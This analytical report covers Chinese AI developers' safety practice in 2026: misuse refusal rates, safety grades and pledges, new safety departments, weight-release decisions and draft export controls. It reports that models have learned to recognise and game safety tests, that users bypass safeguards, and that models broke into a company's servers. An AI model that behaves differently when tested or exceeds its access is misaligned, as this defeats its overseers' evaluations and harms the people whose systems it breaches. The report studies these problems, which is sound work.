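dangerous help = share of requests the model attempts × share of attempts that succeed

A careless but weak model can give dangerous help as often as a careful but strong one. In a hypothetical case, the weak model attempts 40% of requests and succeeds in 10% of those, while the strong model attempts 5% and succeeds in 80%. Both give dangerous help 4% of the time.

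Chinese models have so far been less capable of cyberattacks than American ones. A joint British and American study in July 2026 scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The study measured capability, not safeguards, so the low score isn't evidence of good safety work by Moonshot. But because Kimi was less capable, its safeguard failures probably did less damage than the same failures would have done in an American model.

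That protection shrinks as the models improve. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, CAISI scored DeepSeek's original R1 at 26.7%, its V3.1 at 36.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking at 50.5%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5. All four models were released in 2025. If a developer's conduct and refusal rate had stayed the same over that year, its models would still have become more dangerous. Moonshot has since curbed Kimi's help with cyber offence.

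Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute stresses in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. So an open model's refusal rate is poor evidence of how well the public is protected, though it is still good evidence of how much care the developer took in training.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, put models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or their continued operation. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising such tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80% on this measure. The reasoning of DeepSeek's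 V4 Pro included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional.

This makes the progress of 2026 harder to interpret. If models learned to recognise tests in the same months that their misuse scores improved, some of the improvement may appear only in tests. Arena's requests came from real users, which should make them harder to recognise as tests, but a model might still detect that its environment has no network.

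The evidence on political conformity is probably more reliable than the evidence on loss of control, because political tests are harder for a model to recognize. A question about the 1989 crackdown reads the same whether a student or an evaluator types it, while a scenario in which an agent discovers that engineers plan to shut it down is much easier to identify as fiction. A model that gave the approved answer only to evaluators would also soon get its developer into trouble.

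### The same company under different regulators

The most direct way to isolate the state's influence is to compare one company's products inside and outside China. Nancy Yu did this for ChinaTalk in early 2024, using models from Alibaba, Baichuan and DeepSeek. Yu gave the models seven statements about politics and society and four open-ended questions, both on their Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, an American site where anyone can try open models.

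Alibaba's and Baichuan's models answered political questions more freely on Hugging Face than on the companies' own platforms. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen defended the right to mock political leaders. On Alibaba's platform, it said this depended on the type of regime and, when pressed about China, denied that free speech was a universal value. Asked in Chinese about the rule of law, Baichuan's model mentioned political interference in its answer on Hugging Face but praised the independence of Chinese courts on the company's website.

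DeepSeek's model followed the Party's line in both its hosted and downloaded versions, which suggests that the behavior comes from training rather than a filter. Tests under the national standard now score answers before any filter is applied, so the state-control explanation predicts that hosted and downloaded versions have become more alike since 2024. The China Media Project's later results for DeepSeek fit this prediction, but they can't confirm it for other developers' models.

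Yu also tested Yi, a model from the start-up 01.AI, and found that it appeared to be uncensored on Hugging Face. 01.AI's chatbot was not yet widely available to Chinese consumers, so the company may have had less need to satisfy the CAC. The state-control explanation would predict this lack of censorship, though one model could differ for many reasons.

These comparisons provide real evidence, but they are small. Qwen and Baichuan sometimes gave the opposite response when Yu repeated a question in a new chat, so some differences between platforms could be chance. One difference was the opposite of what was expected. On Hugging Face, Qwen refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump, but it wrote the speech on the Chinese platform. CAISI's comparison of languages is more systematic, but it compares one model's answers to readers of different languages rather than the answers of two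 products.

For products aimed at young people, the evidence consists of rules and company announcements. MiniMax runs Xingye, the Chinese counterpart to Talkie, and China's ban on virtual partners for minors covers Xingye but not Talkie. If state control explains the safeguards, Xingye should refuse romantic role-play with a 15-year-old more reliably than Talkie. There seems to be no published test of both apps using the same requests. Talkie's changes after it disappeared from Apple's store show that its safeguards can tighten without pressure from Beijing, so a small difference between the apps would not prove that the Chinese ban had failed.

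ByteDance announced a firm limit on children's viewing time in China, where officials were demanding one, but only a soft limit abroad, where they were not. In 2021 it said that Douyin, its Chinese video app, would allow children under 14 only 40 minutes a day. TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit for everyone under 18 in 2023, but teenagers could continue by entering a passcode. ByteDance had a commercial reason to keep the foreign limit soft, since its revenue depends on viewing time. Both limits are only what ByteDance announced, and actual use can be quite different. Children played Tencent's games on their parents' accounts, for example.

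## Do firms keep safety commitments that no law compels?

Seventeen Chinese AI companies have promised to look for severe risks in their models and be open about what they find. No law requires this, and nobody fines companies that break the promise. Until autumn 2026, the leading developers had published very little evidence that they were keeping it. Then, within seven weeks, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek each took a step it had not taken before.

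### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments organised the first commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set red lines, meaning capabilities they would consider too dangerous, and to plan what they would do if a model reached one. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others.

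That December, Zhipu, DeepSeek and 15 other companies signed a Chinese version. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry, led the work, and CAICT, the think tank under the ministry, announced it. The companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous weaknesses), disclose the models' capabilities and limits, and create internal structures responsible for safety.

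The Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul ones on securing data and infrastructure, and they include a line on open-source models, but they don't share Seoul's focus on red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while officials were trying to reassure an industry that remembered the last crackdown. Red lines are also the part of the Seoul commitments most likely to stop a company from releasing a model. A company can red-team a model, document its limits and still release it on schedule.

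In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) restated the Chinese commitments, this time without DeepSeek as a signatory. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins to prominent experts.

These promises may not be fully voluntary, since a ministry's own think tank collects them. AIIA working groups produced a similar self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that the groups' recommendations became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company aware of this might have signed to please the ministry, to influence the next rules or because it meant what it promised, and the signature alone is weak evidence for any of these motives.

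### How much have they published?

In the count cited earlier, SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the nine developers' 857 releases since 2021, or 3.6%. Only nine of those results were available by launch day, according to China Economic Review, so customers could consult one at launch for about one release in 95. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

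The 3.6% figure includes models released up to almost four years before the December 2024 pledge, so it doesn't measure how often companies kept their promise. A more generous calculation gives 12%. It assumes that the nine developers released models at a steady pace, which would put about 260 of the 857 after the pledge, and that all 31 published results were for those models. The true share is probably lower, since developers now release models faster than they did in 2021.

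The CAC doesn't publish the safety assessments that developers file, and companies could have run other tests privately, so published results give only a lower limit on how much testing took place. But the pledge covered openness towards the public as well as the government, so a company that tested thoroughly and told only the CAC would have kept about half of it.

A developer can also be open about its research but say little about safety. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* draws on a supplement to a scientific paper and a disclosure page on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek volunteered there that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denied adding such material deliberately in the last phase of pre-training. The Stanford researchers still could not tell whether DeepSeek had collected some of the data, such as e-books, itself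 or taken it from existing datasets.

### The Chinese companies' grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies across countries. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded nine companies. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last.

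| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | D- |

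The three Chinese companies came closest to the top three American companies on current harms, a category that includes privacy, watermarks and performance on safety benchmarks. The Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review. On the index's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and an F is worth 0, they trailed the American companies by an average of about 0.9 points on current harms and 2.3 on risk assessment.

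The state-control explanation predicts this pattern, because Chinese regulators check labels and harmful answers but don't require tests for dangerous capabilities. But part of the pattern may come from the method, because outsiders can run a safety benchmark on any model they can use but learn about a company's internal testing only if the company discloses it. A developer that tested for biological misuse without disclosing it would still score badly on risk assessment.

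The Future of Life Institute attributes the three Chinese ratings largely to "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It says the same of each company, so this cannot explain why Zhipu scored 0.88 and DeepSeek 0.47. One difference is that Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. The institute also calls complete deference to government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. That seems a fair criticism of a company's strategy. A company that obeyed strict government guidance on frontier risks could still be quite safe, but China has no such binding guidance yet.

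None of the three improved between the winter 2025 edition and this one. Zhipu fell from a D to a D-, DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, and Alibaba stayed at D-. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the grades are not perfectly comparable. Still, there was no sign by June 2026 that the companies were gradually keeping more of their commitments.

### Did American signatories do better?

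The Seoul commitments allow the cleanest comparison because Zhipu made the same promise as its American rivals. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all published safety frameworks setting out how they would handle dangerous capabilities, but Zhipu had not.

The law explains some of that difference. California now requires such frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute notes that American companies expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached. But Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks well before any law required them, so the law can't explain all of it. Both companies sell heavily to large businesses and have long faced questions from their own employees about safety. Zhipu sells less to large businesses and has faced fewer such questions.

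American companies have been less faithful to promises that would cost them money. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A published framework can also mean little in practice. xAI has one but received an F overall, partly because the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

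The American signatories mostly delivered the promised documents, then loosened the commitment that could have stopped a launch. The Chinese pledge barely touched on that commitment. Companies in both countries have avoided binding themselves to stop while their rivals continue, and competition looks like a much better explanation for this than anything peculiar to Chinese politics. But the leading American companies were clearly ahead on publication and outside testing, which competition alone doesn't explain.

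### Why would a company volunteer for a state institute's test?

Some Chinese developers submit to outside testing by CAICT. The institute launched its safety benchmark in April 2024, and the AIIA helps it recruit companies. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reviewed three Chinese safety benchmarks in 2025, and CAICT's stood out for its regular updates. According to ChinAI, the 2026 round includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code.

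A company that takes part gets a certificate, which can help with sales, and an early look at what a future compulsory test might require. Taking part also pleases the industry ministry.

Economists have a standard explanation for how such certificates spread without being required. Suppose four developers would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a test, and a buyer knows the four scores but not which developer has which. If nobody shows a certificate, the buyer assumes that each model would score the average, 60. The two best developers then gain by showing theirs. The buyer now assumes 40 for the other two, so the developer with 50 shows its certificate as well. Only the developer with 30 shows nothing, and the buyer can infer its score.

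This works only if buyers look for the certificate and think less of a company that lacks one. The 813 releases that SemiAnalysis found without published safety results suggest that most buyers of Chinese models don't look for such results. State-owned banks and telecom operators may be more interested in a certificate from CAICT, because it reassures them about the product and because nobody will blame an official for buying a model that a state institute approved. With those customers, both the state and the market reward a company for taking the test, so its decision to take it is weak evidence of which one it was responding to.

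Knowing more about which companies take part in CAICT's tests could help separate the two explanations. If companies with many state-linked customers register and those that sell mostly abroad do not, companies probably register mainly to win sales. If both kinds register in equal numbers, pressure from the ministry becomes a more likely explanation.

In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had also begun to build another test of this sort, a benchmark covering concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. Customers already worry about both, so it should be easy to persuade companies to take part. Fewer companies would be willing to take part in a benchmark for loss of control.

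### What Tencent and DeepSeek did in the autumn

When Tencent launched its Hy4 model on November 4, 2026, it promised to publish the weights and a system card, a document describing a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). The 81-page card included evaluations of frontier risks by independent evaluators. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to publish such evaluations.

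*Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. This is more interesting than the card because no binding Chinese rule required it, and a model that has learned less about attacks is probably also worse at defending computer systems, which customers pay for. The cost may have been small, because Tencent earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. A start-up that depended on income from its coding model would have had more to lose.

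DeepSeek's outside assessment followed on November 26. Concordia AI tested a version called V4 Pro 0813. If the number refers to August 13, the results appeared 15 weeks after the model, when programmers had already chosen whether to use it. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia AI found gains, but also that users can bypass the safeguards. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to pay for a test if it could not remove unwelcome findings.

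DeepSeek had not joined the July 2025 commitments and had received an F five months before the assessment appeared. Zhipu had signed commitments in Seoul and again in December 2024, but had not published a framework. The lists of signatories would have wrongly predicted which of the two did more testing, though two companies are too few to establish a general rule.

### ByteDance's two departments

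In August 2026 ByteDance created a data and safety department, covering subjects on which Chinese regulators already penalise companies. Two months later its research arm, Seed, went further. On October 13 the Shanghai news outlet The Paper reported an internal email announcing a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, which is meant to make models act in line with human intentions and safety limits, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* repeats The Paper's description of it as the first such department at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

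The next day Seed advertised ten positions for leading researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) describes the work. The department will write rules for the models' behaviour and build a system for evaluating their safety. It will look for better ways to teach safe behaviour at every stage of training, partly by having models attack and defend against each other automatically. It will try to prepare for risks that nobody has identified by improving how ByteDance monitors a model, blocks dangerous actions and traces their causes. Seed promised the department resources to match those of its frontier model research.

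Adding ten researchers would at least double the usual alignment team at a Chinese developer, if CMLKevin and Sun's estimate of five to ten people is right. Ten would still be a very small group in a company of ByteDance's size. The department's influence will depend less on its headcount than on whether it can delay a model, so a postponed launch would be much better evidence of that influence than a job advertisement.

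Seed's own explanation was partly commercial: it said that safety and alignment no longer only protect against risk but also determine whether a company can use a model at scale. This is plausible for agents, because few businesses will let a program send emails and move money on their behalf if it might ignore instructions. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) also connects the hiring with growing scrutiny of agents in China and the United States.

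ByteDance seems to have borrowed from American laboratories and wants to hire from the same pool of people. It chose San Jose, though it could have found its staff in Beijing if it cared only about satisfying the CAC. It also used the word "preparedness", which OpenAI uses for its own safety framework.

### Officials, customers or the researchers themselves?

Several companies with different businesses changed their conduct within a few weeks, which should favour the state-control explanation under the criteria set out at the beginning. Official interest had grown. TC260 published Framework 3.0, which includes warnings about loss of control, on September 14. Officials also announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, and Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC called AI safety a problem that no single company could solve, according to Thorbecke.

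Other signals pointed the other way. In September the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow frontier development as "fearmongering", and state media called them a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Xi Jinping said in Washington that month that AI must stay under human control, but neither government agreed to slow down. A manager following these signals would probably conclude that Beijing wanted more safety work and no loss of speed. Tencent's system card, DeepSeek's late assessment and ByteDance's new department fit that conclusion fairly well, because none required a company to hold back a launch.

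Embarrassment is another possible cause. Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's findings on October 9, so all nine companies would have known that journalists were paying attention. But the news of Seed's department came only four days later, and a large company can hardly plan a reorganisation that quickly. The report could have influenced Tencent or DeepSeek, though an outside evaluation of frontier risks also takes time to arrange.

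Researchers' own concern had been growing for much longer. Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, according to a Concordia AI database cited in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trained agents at one Chinese laboratory says the team took some of its cues on safety from Western organisations such as METR, an American evaluator. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has publicly called for international cooperation on self-improving AI. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University has tested five open-weight models for early signs of loss of control.

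This concern explains the companies' choices better than their timing, because it had built up over three years while the visible changes came in seven weeks. Official signals fit the timing better, but Framework 3.0 did not call for DeepSeek to hire Concordia AI or for Tencent to remove training data. Nobody outside the companies has seen the internal discussions, but the best guess is that the signals made it easier for managers to approve work that some of their researchers already wanted, and that the growing business in agents made the expense easier to justify.

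The firms' conduct when officials are paying less attention would be a better test. If official attention moves elsewhere in 2027 and Tencent still publishes outside evaluations with its next model, the state's influence was probably smaller than the timing suggests. If instead the system cards get shorter and ByteDance leaves half of its ten positions unfilled, these measures were probably more like Zhang Yiming's overnight apology in 2018, which was a quick and visible response to what officials wanted at the time.

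## Who decides whether a powerful model's weights are released?

Deciding whether to publish a model's weights matters more than hiring safety researchers or paying for outside tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. A company can also do the other two without giving up a launch. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all faced the decision about weights with leading models in 2026, and in October the state proposed export controls that cover the largest models.

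### Alibaba closes Qwen and opens it again

Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. By mid-August it had gone back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8, including those of its top "Max" model. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks Alibaba most likely withheld the earlier weights for commercial reasons, because it has a large cloud business.

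Alibaba also asked the outside companies that host Qwen 3.8 for a share of their revenue, as Moonshot had done. Such a fee reduces how much money a cloud company loses by releasing a model's weights. If, hypothetically, Alibaba makes a profit of 25 yuan on every 100 yuan a customer spends on Qwen, and an outside host charges the same price and pays Alibaba 25% of it, Alibaba earns just as much when the customer moves to that host. The real terms may be less generous to Alibaba, but it evidently considered revenue when it reopened the model.

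Safety concerns don't explain the reversal well. If Qwen 3.6 was too dangerous to release, its successor, which was presumably more capable, should have been too. Much better safeguards could have made the difference, but users can remove safeguards from an open model. A state instruction doesn't explain the reversal well either. Officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the best models in June and consulted Alibaba about them, so a company following their lead would be unlikely to release its best model openly again that summer. The state may have privately ordered Alibaba to close Qwen 3.6, but there is no public evidence that it did.

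### Kimi K3 and the conference in Shanghai

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on July 16. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The next day Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech encouraging open source. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, calls the launch "seemingly coordinated".

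The timing is some evidence of state involvement, but Moonshot could easily have chosen the date on its own. The conference brought investors and journalists to Shanghai, and visitors to Moonshot's booth who followed the company on social media could win free use of its models. Moonshot may also have wanted to launch before any new restrictions. Eight days earlier, Reuters had reported that officials were considering limits on the most advanced models.

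The weights seem to have followed the launch by more than a week. On July 24, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) still described their release as a promise. Webster's August 17 article counted K3 among the models that China had allowed companies to distribute openly. Nothing in this reporting links the gap to a safety review.

American and British government testers found that K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Moonshot later restricted Kimi's help with cyber offence. This order suggests that the company took the risk more seriously after the release than before. Moonshot might have acted because the test embarrassed it, because American cloud companies were considering hosting Kimi, or because Chinese officials were worried about cyberattacks. The public evidence does not show which of these motives applied.

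### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Zhipu is the only one of the three to publicly give a safety reason for withholding weights. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, selected security partners would use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

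Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to grow as much as it did, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article adds that while Zhipu delayed releasing the weights, it sold access to the model through its API and through coding subscriptions at US$18 to US$168 a month. Selling access was partly consistent with the delay, because a company can block requests and close accounts on its own service, but hackers could still pay to use the model without waiting for the weights.

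The commercial benefit of the delay was probably modest. Zhipu's annualised revenue had reached US$1.6 billion by the end of August, so two weeks of sales come to about US$62 million. Most of those customers would have paid anyway, since few could run a model with 753 billion parameters themselves. The publicity may have been worth more. Warning that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately also advertises it, and Zhipu published the benchmark scores with the warning.

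Zhipu also set the length of the review in advance, at two weeks. A review that could stop a release would have to allow for a bad result, so the two weeks look more like a head start for defenders, which is still useful. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Defenders also benefit from open models. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because the leading American models refused to help.

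Zhipu released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash while it was still withholding those of the full model. Flash had been running on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, and Zhipu published its weights the same week it confirmed that Ox Alpha was Flash. A smaller model is probably less dangerous, but Zhipu's reasons for thinking this one safe enough are not known. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) described the full model as downloadable on October 22. It is unclear whether Zhipu met its own late-August deadline.

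The evidence that the state instructed Zhipu is circumstantial. Zhipu was among the companies officials had consulted in July, and in October the same officials proposed restricting AI that helps find security flaws. The company may have guessed what they wanted. It also had to consider how Americans would react, as Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be looking for ways to regulate open models. The best guess is that Zhipu did worry about GLM-5.3 and chose a precaution that required little sacrifice.

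None of these companies has said who approved its decision, and no official order or approval has become public. A chief executive, a board or a government official acting informally could have made the final decision in any of these cases.

### Xi's speech and the ministry's consultations

In his speech on July 17, Xi told developers to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", and many foreign observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster points out that the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed. Xi also called in the speech for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control.

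Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina forum that this was Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that China's leaders mean exactly what foreign safety researchers mean by loss of control. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a "subtle but meaningful" change, because leaders' speeches used to mention safety only at the end or in a passing phrase.

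The commerce ministry had been considering restrictions for weeks. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the ministry's closed-door talks with companies to June and says the options ranged from light registration requirements for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The companies consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank (FDD, 2026).

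Some of the ideas had little to do with how a model might affect its users. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials asked whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. They also considered closer checks on foreign takeovers of companies that make AI agents, an obvious response to Meta's purchase of Manus.

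The companies' objections are publicly known only second-hand. Two lawyers who attended the discussions said that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria and took up many of the companies' concerns, which the lawyers did not list, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The strictest option in July was to bar some models from public release, while the October draft lets companies publish weights with an automatic licence. Lobbying may explain the difference, as it partly did with the 2023 rules on generative AI. But Xi praised openness between July and October, which would have made a ban awkward for a ministry to impose.

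### What the October proposal covers

On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15, and a final version does not seem to have appeared yet.

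The draft bans the export of models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and restricts the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It also restricts the export of a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for capability. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, lists Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above the parameter limit.

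The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to a foreign party. Foreigners can still use a restricted model over the internet because the technology stays with the developer. Under the commerce ministry's explanation, published by Xinhua, the same model is therefore treated quite differently depending on how a foreign customer gets access to it.

| How the model or its technology reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
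|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Copy installed on a foreign customer's machines | Ordinary licence |
| Technology on the prohibited list, such as AI that writes and alters malware | Banned |

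Companies already have to register before they export any of the listed technologies, even though the catalogue is still a draft. The commerce ministry's announcement, 商务部 (2026), requires registration for selling the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, passing control of its owner to a foreign party, and anything else the ministry names. The last item lets officials widen the requirement without waiting for the final rules. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

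### Is the purpose safety or keeping know-how?

The commerce ministry gives safety as a main reason for the controls. It says that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI-written malware against power grids, military systems or government networks, and that the controls will help keep AI under human control. The proposed bans on malware technology and on some technology involving dangerous microbes fit this explanation well.

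The draft's treatment of large models fits the aim of preventing misuse much less well. Installing a restricted model privately for one known hospital in Singapore requires an ordinary licence, while releasing the weights to everyone, including malware writers, requires only an automatic one. A rule meant mainly to prevent misuse would control public release more strictly than private installation. The draft makes more sense if officials want to stop foreign companies from buying Chinese technology cheaply. It also suits their wish for Chinese models to spread, and published weights reveal less about how to train a model than a full technology transfer would.

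The numerical limits also measure size and rank rather than danger. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each word or piece of a word (a token), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token. To reach 10^26 operations, it would have needed 10^26 / (6 × 40 billion), or about 420 trillion tokens, far more text than developers are known to use. It also has 753 billion parameters in total, well under 2 trillion. Two of the three conditions for large models would therefore not cover the one model whose own developer thought it too risky to publish immediately. Its ranking or the separate entry on AI that helps find security flaws might still bring it under the controls.

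A top-ten ranking is an odd measure of danger because it only compares models with each other. All ten could be harmless, or the eleventh could also be capable of designing an attack. The ranking does identify the technology that foreign competitors would most like to have.

Chinese commentators mostly describe the catalogue's purpose as protecting technology. 南风窗 writes of a new stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first, and traces the catalogue partly to the Manus case. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who says the changes will stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies, and another expert, who also mentions international peace. Both motives are probably real, but the wish to keep know-how seems to have shaped the details on large models more.

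In its answers to reporters, the ministry did not make clear whether the ban on malware technology covers only specialised tools or also general models that write malware well. If it covers general models, publishing the weights of a very capable one could be illegal, because companies can't get licences for prohibited technologies.

### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations by October 22, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the announcement (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

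The procedure took at most six days, so it can't have involved much testing. In its announcement, the ministry asks mainly about the exporter, recipient and destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. It does not mention safety tests. The registrations therefore show that two companies quickly obeyed a formal demand, as Didi and Meta had done, but they are not evidence that either company's models are safe.

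They also had commercial value. An analyst told Cailian Press (财联社) that foreign customers had been hesitating over the legal risks of Chinese models and would now trust them more. A start-up founder said that companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits were. Even so, the state has gained a new way to learn about models before their release. If other developers register forthcoming models too, the ministry will have advance notice of many strong releases, and it could fairly easily turn an automatic licence into a real review.

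### Has Beijing decided?

Webster argues that it has not. He writes that officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. He expects them to curb open releases only when security risks that they can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits, which may happen later than foreigners expect.

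He thinks dissidents' use of open models is an unlikely trigger, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. Cyberattacks are a more likely one, but China is already vulnerable to skilled attackers, and a better model helps only those who also have the expertise and computing power to use it. A demonstration that a model could help make a new pathogen might alarm the leadership, but officials could respond by requiring developers to filter training data instead of banning open weights.

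Finally, Webster argues that China can learn from American accidents. If the best Chinese models are about six months behind, the Americans should encounter new dangers first, and Beijing would have time to stop the next release. The break-in at Hugging Face was such an accident, but three months later the October draft still offered automatic licences for open models. This supports Webster's view that officials will tolerate a good deal of risk.

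But the argument has two weaknesses. Officials may have allowed K3 because they had not assessed it properly, since no single Chinese body has both the expertise and the authority to do so. American accidents are also an imperfect warning, because the leading American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse. An open model with the same abilities could cause trouble nobody had seen before.

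Other analysts expect Beijing to act sooner. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted in the DigiChina forum that Xi's speech would soon lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. CNAS, an American think tank, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because the consequences of misjudging an open model spread worldwide. CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri thinks the October draft signalled a possible shift away from open weights.

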